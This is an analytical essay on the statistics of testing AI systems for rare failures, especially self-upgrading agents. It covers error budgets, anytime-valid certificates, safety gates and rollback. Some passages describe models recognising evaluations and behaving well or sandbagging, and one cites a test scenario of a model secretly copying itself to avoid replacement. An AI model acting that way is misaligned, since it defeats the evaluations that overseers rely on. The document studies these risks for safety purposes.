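Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can settle the failure probability of a general-purpose AI system, because its possible inputs and outputs are practically unlimited. This reason isn't enough by itself, because a statistical test doesn't have to cover every input. If 3,000 inputs are drawn at random from a fixed mix, the results support the same claim about the failure rate whether the mix contains a million possible inputs or infinitely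 many. Navaie's stronger objection is that the behaviour of AI systems and their users changes.

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) shows how much a program's accuracy depends on the mix of animals in the test. The example program recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 percent on a test with nine cats to every dog, 86 percent with the ratio reversed, and 90.7 percent with the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany.

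As with stress tests, a tester can correct for the mix of requests in a test only by knowing the mix in real use, which can change quickly for a language model. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to one in 10,000 ordinary requests and one in 100 coded requests. If coded requests rise from 0.1 to 1 percent of use, perhaps because attackers share what works, the overall rate of harmful answers nearly doubles even though the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt in this way, but did not study how it would affect their forecasts.

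Existing benchmarks do not resemble ordinary use. Kaur compared two of them with about 9,000 real user queries and found that prompts within the benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This may matter less because the benchmarks are meant to represent attackers. But Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so nobody outside the companies can check whether the benchmarks resemble them.

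AI agents raise a further difficulty because they take actions as well as answer questions. An agent is a language model with software that feeds it information and carries out its commands through tools such as a web browser or a file system. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that describe a situation and ask the model what it would do.

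In Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's example, a test might tell a model that its developer will replace it tomorrow, point out that it could secretly copy itself, and ask whether it would. A working agent would have to piece together the same situation from company documents, chat messages about lunch and a cheerful email about the new version, and nobody would mention that it could copy itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young admit that their evidence is preliminary and that models' answers may turn out to predict their actions.

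The objection applies to some of the forecasts of rare failures. Jones and colleagues also predicted how often a model would seek power or resist being switched off, using multiple-choice questions, and they warn that the answers might not reflect its behaviour elsewhere. A forecast can therefore be accurate about a million answers while it remains uncertain how the model would act as an agent.

### Models that recognise a test

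Unlike an aircraft's flight controller, an AI model might behave better when it is being tested, if it can tell an evaluation from real use. Kaur cites evidence that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. If a model can recognise a test, the test is not representative of real use, even if every prompt is a copy of a real one.

If the model recognises only some test prompts, the tester can compensate by running more trials. Suppose an unacceptable model recognises 90 percent of the test prompts and behaves well on those. Only a tenth of the trials then provide evidence, so the tester needs about 921,000 clean trials instead of 92,097.

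More trials do not help if the model recognises that the whole evaluation is a test. Suppose an unacceptable model has a 5 percent chance of doing so and behaving well throughout. It then has at least a 5 percent chance of passing, however long the test is. If the odds that the model is unacceptable start at 1 to 1, a clean result can lower them only to about 1 to 20, even when the alternative is a model that never causes harm. Kaur's example requires odds of 1 to 100.

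The acceptable model in Kaur's calculation has a harm rate of p/2, so it has only a 1 percent chance of passing the 92,097 trials. An unacceptable model is now about five times as likely to pass, so a clean result should make the developer more suspicious that the model is unacceptable. Salako and Zhao found the same effect with correlated tests. The effect would disappear if the developer had good reason to expect acceptable models to be much safer than p/2.

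Testers can check an evaluation by running it on a model known to be harmful. If that model passes, the evaluation is useless. If the model fails, they learn how well the evaluation detects a model that does not hide its behaviour. Kaur warns that this check will overstate the value of a pass by the model they want to test if that model is better at recognising evaluations than the harmful one.

### When each trial is a long task

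An agent may work on one task for hours, taking hundreds or thousands of actions. If each action has a one in 100,000 chance of causing harm, about one in 10,000 tasks would cause harm in a test where each task takes ten actions, compared with about one in 100 in use, where each task takes a thousand. The tester can allow for this difference by counting actions instead of tasks, but only if the risk per action stays constant.

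An agent's failure rate may well increase during a long task. After several hours, the agent may have lost track of an early instruction or acquired a password. A million short tasks would not reveal such failures, just as day-long tests of the 787's control units would not reveal the overflow. A tester who knew which states were dangerous could use importance sampling to start the agent in a state that resembles the middle of a long task.

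Otherwise, the tester has to run long tasks and count each as one trial. If each takes a day, 92,097 of them would take one agent about 252 years. A thousand copies of the agent could finish in three months, if the developer didn't change the model in the meantime.

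## What follows for an agent that upgrades itself

A self-upgrading agent is an AI system that changes its own code, weights or tools, or builds its successor, and decides whether to adopt the change. It can test a new version before adopting it, but it will usually run that version for far longer than the test lasted, so a fault that the test didn't reveal has many more chances to cause a failure.

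### A short trial and a long period of use

The following calculation is simple arithmetic, not the result of an experiment. Suppose that the new version contains a fault that causes failures at a constant rate of λ per hour. The agent runs this version for a trial of T hours and, if nothing goes wrong, for another H hours in use. The fault gets through the trial with probability e^(−λT) and then causes at least one failure in use with probability 1 − e^(−λH). The probability of both is

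P = e^(−λT) × (1 − e^(−λH)).

The table shows the result for a trial of 1,000 hours followed by 100,000 hours of use.

| Failure rate per hour | Chance of passing the trial | Chance of then failing in use | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.005% | almost 100% | 0.005% |
| 10⁻³ | 37% | almost 100% | 37% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 90% | almost 100% | 90% |
| 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 99% | 63% | 63% |
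| 10⁻⁶ | 99.9% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 99.99% | 1% | 1% |

The trial almost always reveals a fault that causes a failure every hundred hours, and a fault that causes one every ten million hours probably won't matter during the period of use. The most dangerous rate is

λ = ln(1 + H/T) / H,

which here is 0.000046 per hour, or one failure in about 21,700 hours. A fault with this rate has about a 95 percent chance of passing the trial and then causing a failure. The faults to fear have rates between 1/H and 1/T, which in this example means between one failure in 100,000 hours and one in 1,000.

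These figures assume that the fault exists. If b is the probability that an upgrade introduces a dangerous fault, the chance that the agent adopts the upgrade and later fails is at most b times the highest value of P, whatever the fault's rate. That highest value depends only on the ratio of the period of use to the length of the trial.

| Period of use, compared with the trial | Highest chance of passing and then failing |
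|---|---|
| 100 times as long | 95% |
| 10 times as long | 72% |
| Equally long | 25% |
| A tenth as long | 3.5% |
| A hundredth as long | 0.4% |

### Testing with thousands of copies

An agent made of software can copy itself, which makes long trials much easier. Butler and Finelli thought that aircraft engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies, but 30,000 copies of an agent running for 100 hours each accumulate three million hours in just over four days. If none of them fails, the usual formula gives 95 percent confidence that the new version fails less than once in a million hours. If a single copy then uses the upgrade for 100,000 hours, the chance that the upgrade passes the trial and then fails in use is at most 1.2 percent, compared with at most 95 percent for the 1,000-hour trial.

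The advantage disappears if all 30,000 copies adopt the upgrade. In their first 100 hours of use, they run for as many total hours as they did in the whole trial, and the highest chance of a failure somewhere rises to 25 percent. After a year they have run for 263 million hours, and that chance is 94 percent. When the same number of copies run in the trial and in use, that number cancels out of the comparison, so only the calendar time of each matters.

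Whether this matters depends on what a failure does. At one failure in a million hours, the copies would together fail about 263 times in a year, although each has less than a 1 percent chance of failing in that time. That may be acceptable if each failure spoils one customer's spreadsheet, but not if one failure could destroy a database that all the copies share.

Running more copies also doesn't help with unrealistic tasks, a weak oracle, an agent that recognises that it is being tested, or a fault that appears only after more than 100 hours of continuous running.

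Running the copies at the same time has a further weakness, because they are all tested over the same four days. Those days may not include the end of a tax year, a stock market crash or a change to a website that many of the copies use. If a fault depends on such an event, all the copies may pass the trial and later fail together.

### Errors that add up over many upgrades

Suppose that each upgrade an agent adopts has a 0.1 percent chance of being bad. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one of 1,000 upgrades is bad is

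1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Any constant chance leads to the same problem eventually. The agent can avoid it by making each test stricter than the last. Let δ be the total chance of error that its owner will accept, and let the chance that a bad candidate passes the kth test be at most

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

Since 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), these allowances add up to no more than δ, however many tests there are. So the chance that the agent ever adopts a bad upgrade is at most δ, even if the upgrades aren't independent.

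To meet this allowance, a test must run without failure for ln(1/αₖ)/λ₀ hours, where λ₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate. In the table, δ is 5 percent and λ₀ is one failure per million hours.

| Test number | Allowed chance of error | Hours without a failure | Time with 30,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 | 3.7 million | 5 days |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 7.7 million | 11 days |
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 16.8 million | 23 days |
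| 1,000,000 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 30.6 million | 43 days |

The thousandth test is 500,000 times as strict as the first but only 4.6 times as long. Lowering the acceptable failure rate, however, lengthens every test in proportion. If the limit were one failure in a billion hours, every figure in the last two columns would be a thousand times larger, and the first test would take 14 years with 30,000 copies. Even at one in a million, the first 1,000 tests would take the same number of copies 56 years, an average of about three weeks per upgrade.

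The agent must count every test, including the ones that candidates fail. Otherwise it could generate variants until one passed by luck. If 20 bad candidates each have a 5 percent chance of passing, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one does. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) therefore count every test against the budget, even one that stops halfway, and don't let a restart reset the count.

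The tests must also be able to get longer. If a developer can never run more than ten million failure-free hours per test, only the first 32 candidates can pass under the budget in the table. After that, even a test with no failures isn't strong enough evidence.

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, describes a similar conflict for gates that classify proposed changes as safe or unsafe. If the two kinds overlap in the features that the gate measures, a stricter gate also rejects more of the safe changes. At step n,

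(chance of accepting a safe change) ≤ C × (chance of accepting an unsafe change)^β,

where C and β depend on the overlap and β is less than one. Suppose that the two kinds differ by one standard deviation on a bell-shaped score. A gate that lets through one unsafe change in a million then accepts only about 87 safe ones in a million. If the allowed error at step n shrinks at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, with p greater than one, the total risk is finite, but so is the expected number of accepted improvements, and the agent eventually stops improving. Scrivens notes that an error shrinking slightly more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), can keep the total risk finite without stopping improvement altogether, although the accepted improvements then accumulate very slowly.

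These calculations take the overlap as given. A tester can tell good candidates from bad ones more reliably by running each for longer, which is why the tests in the table can continue indefinitely. Wu and colleagues likewise conclude that acceptances must eventually stop if the strength of the evidence from each test has a fixed limit, but that larger tests can avoid this.

An error budget doesn't prevent a slow decline if each test allows a small loss. Wu and colleagues cite Feng, Emerson and Simon, who studied how medical software can gradually get worse through a series of updates, each not much worse than the last. If every upgrade may raise the failure rate by 5 percent, 100 upgrades could multiply it by about 130. Testing each version against the same absolute limit avoids this problem.

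### Accepting a change because of a proof or a score

The hours in the table come from tests that look for failures. Most rules proposed for self-upgrading agents depend instead on whether the new version performs better. The most demanding of these, from Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003), lets a program rewrite any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.

The program starts with a utility function that measures success and axioms that describe its hardware, code and environment. It searches through possible rewrites and proofs until it can prove that making a specific rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Since leaving the code alone includes continuing the search, the proof also shows that waiting for a better rewrite isn't worthwhile. The program can replace its utility function, but only if the replacement scores higher under the old one.

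Whether such a proof excludes rare harm depends on the utility function. Schmidhuber's main example is the expected total of future rewards. Suppose an upgrade earns one extra unit of reward on every task but loses 500,000 units once in a million tasks. It still gains half a unit per task on average, so the program could correctly prove the upgrade useful and adopt it. Schmidhuber also allows a utility function based on the worst case, which would rule this upgrade out. With either function, the proof is reliable only if the axioms describe the machine and the world accurately.

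Schmidhuber's paper is theoretical, and he accepts that the program must ignore any improvement it can't prove with its available time and memory. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes to AI systems. A new testing tool, for example, may help an agent in one setting and confuse it in another. They replace the proof with scores on programming benchmarks.

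Their system keeps an archive of coding agents whose language models never change. At each step it picks an agent, usually one with a high score and few descendants. That agent reads its own test logs, proposes an improvement and writes it into a copy of its code. The copy then attempts 10 tasks, and if it can still edit code, another 50. The best agents attempt 200 in total. Any agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a later change may build on it.

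There is good evidence that the agent's average success rate rose. After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50 percent of the tasks in its sample from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, success rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. When the first agent and the SWE-bench agent both used a language model that had played no part in the search, their success rates were 19 and 59.5 percent, respectively.

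A 30-point gain on a 200-task benchmark is almost no evidence about rare failures. A fault that affects one task in 1,000 has an 82 percent chance of not appearing in 200 tasks. If it appears once, it lowers the score by half a percentage point, which is easy to miss beside such a gain. Zhang and colleagues themselves call benchmark gains necessary but insufficient, and they did not deploy the agents. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) adds that changes accepted for their measured performance may suit only the test tasks or make an agent lose earlier abilities.

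Later systems have changed how the search works. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of all of an agent's descendants. This method may find better agents sooner, but it still relies on scores.

### Certificates with a limited chance of error

A higher score can also be luck. Wu and colleagues therefore separate the search for a promising change from the test that confirms it. The agent first freezes the candidate and reserves part of the error budget. It then draws new tasks and runs both the old and new versions on each one. If scores range from 0 to 1 and the number of tasks n is fixed in advance, the agent can accept the change when

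average gain − √(2 ln(1/αₖ) / n) > 0.

If the tasks are a random sample from the right mix, the chance of ever accepting a change that doesn't raise the average score is at most δ. The agent must not be able to alter the test, the budget records or the code that makes the decision.

To have a probability of at least 1 − β of accepting a change whose true average gain is μ, it is enough to use more than

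(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/αₖ) + √ln(1/β))²

tasks. For the first test in the table and a 95 percent chance of acceptance, a gain of 10 percentage points takes about 2,700 tasks, and a gain of one point takes about 270,000.

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues let a program adjust its method for calculating integrals in 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. When the program accepted any change that looked better on eight tasks, it adopted at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5 percent of the runs. With the error budget, it adopted none and its final success rate rose from 75.8 to 77.7 percent, but it needed about nine times as many comparisons. An ordinary test with a 5 percent error limit for each proposal did just as well with slightly fewer comparisons than the error budget.

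The budget's advantage was clearer in simulations with made-up gains and losses. At most 0.2 percent of runs with the budget included a bad acceptance, compared with 3 to 4 percent for the ordinary test. But almost all of the ordinary test's extra errors were changes that had no effect. The budget also made the program reject more of the useful changes, and the program's average performance was lower.

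Wu and colleagues also tested the rule on a program that recognises images. One change to the program's training raised its accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on 25,000 random draws from a fixed set of images, and the rule accepted the change. The next candidate looked slightly better during development but was no better in the confirmation test, so the rule rejected it.

The accepted version was right on 3,941 draws where the old one had been wrong, and wrong on 954 where the old one had been right. This is a large improvement in accuracy, but the certificate's calculation would have counted a catastrophe among those 954 new errors the same as any other error. Wu and colleagues state that their result "does not bound catastrophic tail losses".

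An agent that checks results as they arrive can wrongly accept a change by stopping at a lucky moment. Anytime-valid tests limit this risk and can be understood as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and stakes a fixed fraction of it on each task, betting that the new version will do better. If the new version is no better on average, the tester's money can't be expected to grow, so the chance that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The agent can therefore check the results after every task and accept the change as soon as the money reaches that level.

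Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, builds such a test into a larger system. The system runs both versions of the agent on the same tasks and calculates a cautious lower limit on the average gain. It then subtracts a correction because an upgraded agent may change the situations it later meets. If the result shows at most a small permitted loss, the agent adopts the change. Otherwise it keeps the old version, possibly forever.

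Sengupta doesn't prove that these parts are safe together. On 52 software problems, additions to the agent raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. But these results don't test the rule for accepting changes, because Sengupta left it out of the runs to save time.

A higher average can also hide losses on tasks the agent used to handle well. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study changes to an agent's harness, the prompts, code and tools around its language model. They measure gains on tasks that the old version failed separately from changes on tasks it handled successfully. Let Z be the old version's failure rate, L the contribution that the failed tasks make to the overall gain, and D the average size of the change on the other tasks. In the worst case every change on those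 other tasks is a loss, so the overall gain is at least

L − (1 − Z) × D.

For example, suppose an agent fails 20 percent of its tasks, and an upgrade that lets it solve some of them adds five percentage points to its overall success rate. If its success rate on the other 80 percent changes by five points on average, the overall rate loses at most four points, which leaves a net gain of at least one.

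A rule based on this calculation may accept very few changes. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, an AI system generated 288 outputs meant to improve a programming agent. When they tested the candidates repeatedly on separate tasks, about a third seemed to meet the target. Only two had passed the original validation, which used 48 tasks in each setting. One of the rejected changes later proved to improve performance on the separate tasks by at least 5.6 percentage points. Cai and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, validating a further gain takes more testing as the agent approaches a perfect score. Their main guarantees also concern averages, so a rare disaster could go undetected among the successful tasks.

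An agent may also become too flexible to learn from the data it has. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) illustrate this in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* with a program that classifies points on a line by the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can fit any labels, even random ones, on d + 1 points. If the program raises the degree whenever this improves its results, it may eventually fit its data perfectly without learning anything about new points.

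Their rule therefore allows a change only if it improves the results on independent validation data by a set margin and the family of programs that the agent could reach stays below a limit on flexibility. For the polynomials, this limit is a maximum degree that depends on the number of training examples. They prove that if the data come independently from one fixed source, this flexibility must stay bounded for an agent to keep a general guarantee that it can learn.

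This guarantee is also about average error. Bounds of this type typically scale with the square root of the ratio of flexibility to the number of examples. With a flexibility of 100 and a million examples, the bound is about 1 percent, ignoring constants. That is useful protection against overfitting, but a 1 percent error rate is 10,000 times higher than one in a million.

### A better average with a rare disaster

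Suppose that an agent compares its old and new versions on 10,000 tasks, and that the new version has a fault that causes a disaster once in a million tasks. The chance that the comparison misses the disaster is

(1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99 percent.

Running both versions on the same tasks makes their averages easier to compare, because neither gets an easier set, but it doesn't make the disaster any more likely to appear.

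Even in the one case in a hundred where the disaster appears in testing, the rule may still accept the upgrade. One failure in 10,000 tests lowers the average score by only a hundredth of a percentage point. With a 5 percent chance of error, the margin in Wu and colleagues' formula is about 2.4 points, so an upgrade that improved the average by 5 points would pass even though the tests had recorded the disaster.

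One remedy is to score disasters much lower than ordinary failures, but this would greatly increase the number of tasks required by Wu and colleagues' formula. If a disaster is a million times as bad as the gain from one task, that gain occupies only a millionth of the scale, and the formula would require about 27 trillion tasks. A test designed for rare, large losses would need far fewer, but showing with 95 percent confidence that the disaster rate is below one in a million would still take about three million tasks without a disaster.

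An agent therefore needs a second rule for severe failures. It can compare averages to decide whether an upgrade is useful, and run a test that allows no severe failures to put an upper limit on how often the upgrade causes them. A single severe failure in that test should be enough to reject the upgrade, however much the average improves.

### Smaller changes

If the agent can't run the second test for long enough, it can try to make the upgrade easier to trust. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that changes one component of its harness at a time, tests the old and new versions on the same tasks, and keeps the information needed to reverse the change. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) gives a reason to examine components separately: one update may alter several of them, and judging the update as a whole can obscure the change that affects safety.

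Small changes make it easier to find the cause of a problem and work out which tasks the change could affect. But they don't reduce the total risk if the agent makes more of them. Dividing one upgrade into 100 steps means either running 100 tests or relying on an analysis of what each step can affect. A small edit can also have a large effect. For example, removing one character from a command that deletes old files could make it delete every file.

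*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates*, a second paper by Scrivens (2026), measures a change by how much it could affect behaviour. Let m be the smallest distance by which the old version avoids unsafe behaviour, such as the gap between a robot and an obstacle. Let L be an upper limit on how far its behaviour can shift for each unit of change in its parameters. Any change smaller than

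r = m / L

then keeps the robot clear of the obstacle. Scrivens applied the rule to a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters. All 500 proposed changes were within the radius and safe, whereas 18 gates that tried to classify changes as safe or unsafe all failed to combine limited risk with continued improvement.

The permitted changes become very small in larger systems. With proven values of L, the radius shrank from 0.009 for a controller with 84 parameters to 0.00003 for one with 17,408. For a language model with 7.6 billion parameters, Scrivens could only estimate L, so the guarantee depends on the estimate being high enough. The agent can change further by repeatedly checking its safety and starting a new radius from the version it has just checked, but it then relies on those checks. In the language-model experiment, a set of 50 prompts revealed 20 safety violations that a simpler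 check had missed. Staying within a small radius can preserve the behaviour that testers have checked, but doesn't show how the agent behaves in situations they left out.

### Proving a few properties and limiting the damage

Engineers may be able to prove one property of an upgrade even if proving that the entire upgrade is beneficial is hopeless. Schmidhuber himself expected limited rewrites to be easier to justify than complete ones. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends enforcing safety invariants, which are conditions that must remain true after every change. For instance, a small program between an agent and a bank account could block any transfer that would bring the day's total above $1,000. Engineers would need to prove only that this program enforces the limit, whatever requests the agent sends.

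The agent must not be able to change that program. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) keeps all its safeguards in parts that the agent can't modify, and recommends that people review the new code before using it. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) allows changes only to components on an approved list, but acknowledges that such restrictions may reject useful deeper changes. A proof about money transfers doesn't stop the agent from publishing confidential files, so somebody has to identify each important property before it can be proved.

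Limiting the damage a failure can do reduces the amount of testing needed. The expected loss per hour is the failure rate multiplied by the cost of a failure, so cutting the maximum cost from $1 million to $1,000 lowers the limit on expected loss as much as making failures a thousand times rarer. To keep the same limit on expected loss, a test then has to show a rate of at most one failure per million hours instead of one per billion, which takes three million failure-free hours instead of three billion.

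Zhang and colleagues limited the possible damage in their experiments by running each agent in an isolated environment with a strict time limit. *Code as Agent Harness* recommends releasing changes to a few users first and keeping a way to return to the old version. According to Cai and colleagues, a system called MOSS requires the user's approval before installing an upgrade and can restore the previous version if the new one fails its health checks.

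Restoring an earlier version works only if somebody notices the failure and the damage is reversible. It can't make a secret private again after the program has published it. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about money and computing time, which the agent doesn't get back either. Isolation is also harder to maintain outside the laboratory, because a useful agent usually needs access to the things it could damage.

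### Declining the upgrade

The agent can also keep the old version. *Code as Agent Harness* argues that a harness should change only when evidence justifies the change, and Sengupta's rule is to keep the old version whenever the evidence is too weak.

A rough calculation shows when declining makes sense. Suppose that an upgrade gains g dollars per hour for H hours, and that a dangerous fault would cost C dollars. Let W be the highest chance that such a fault passes the trial and then causes a failure. If the agent assumes the worst about the fault's rate, it should adopt the upgrade only if

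gH > b × W × C,

where b is again the probability that the upgrade introduces a dangerous fault. The table assumes a gain of one dollar per hour and 100,000 hours of use by a single copy.

| Hours in the trial | Cost of a failure | Decline if the chance of a dangerous fault is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100 million | 0.1% |
| 3 million | $100 million | 8% |
| 1,000 | $1 million | 11% |

After the short trial, the agent would have to be 99.9 percent sure that the upgrade was free of dangerous faults. Testing for 3,000 times as long lowers this to about 92 percent. Reducing the harm from a failure to a hundredth lowers it slightly more, to about 89 percent, with no testing beyond the short trial.

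The calculation treats the old version as free of dangerous faults. If the old version has such faults, declining the upgrade keeps them, so the agent should compare the risks of the two versions. A small gain in speed is rarely worth a new risk of disaster, but a repair to a fault that already causes disasters may be worth adopting after a short trial, even if the agent can't show that the repaired version meets its preferred limit.
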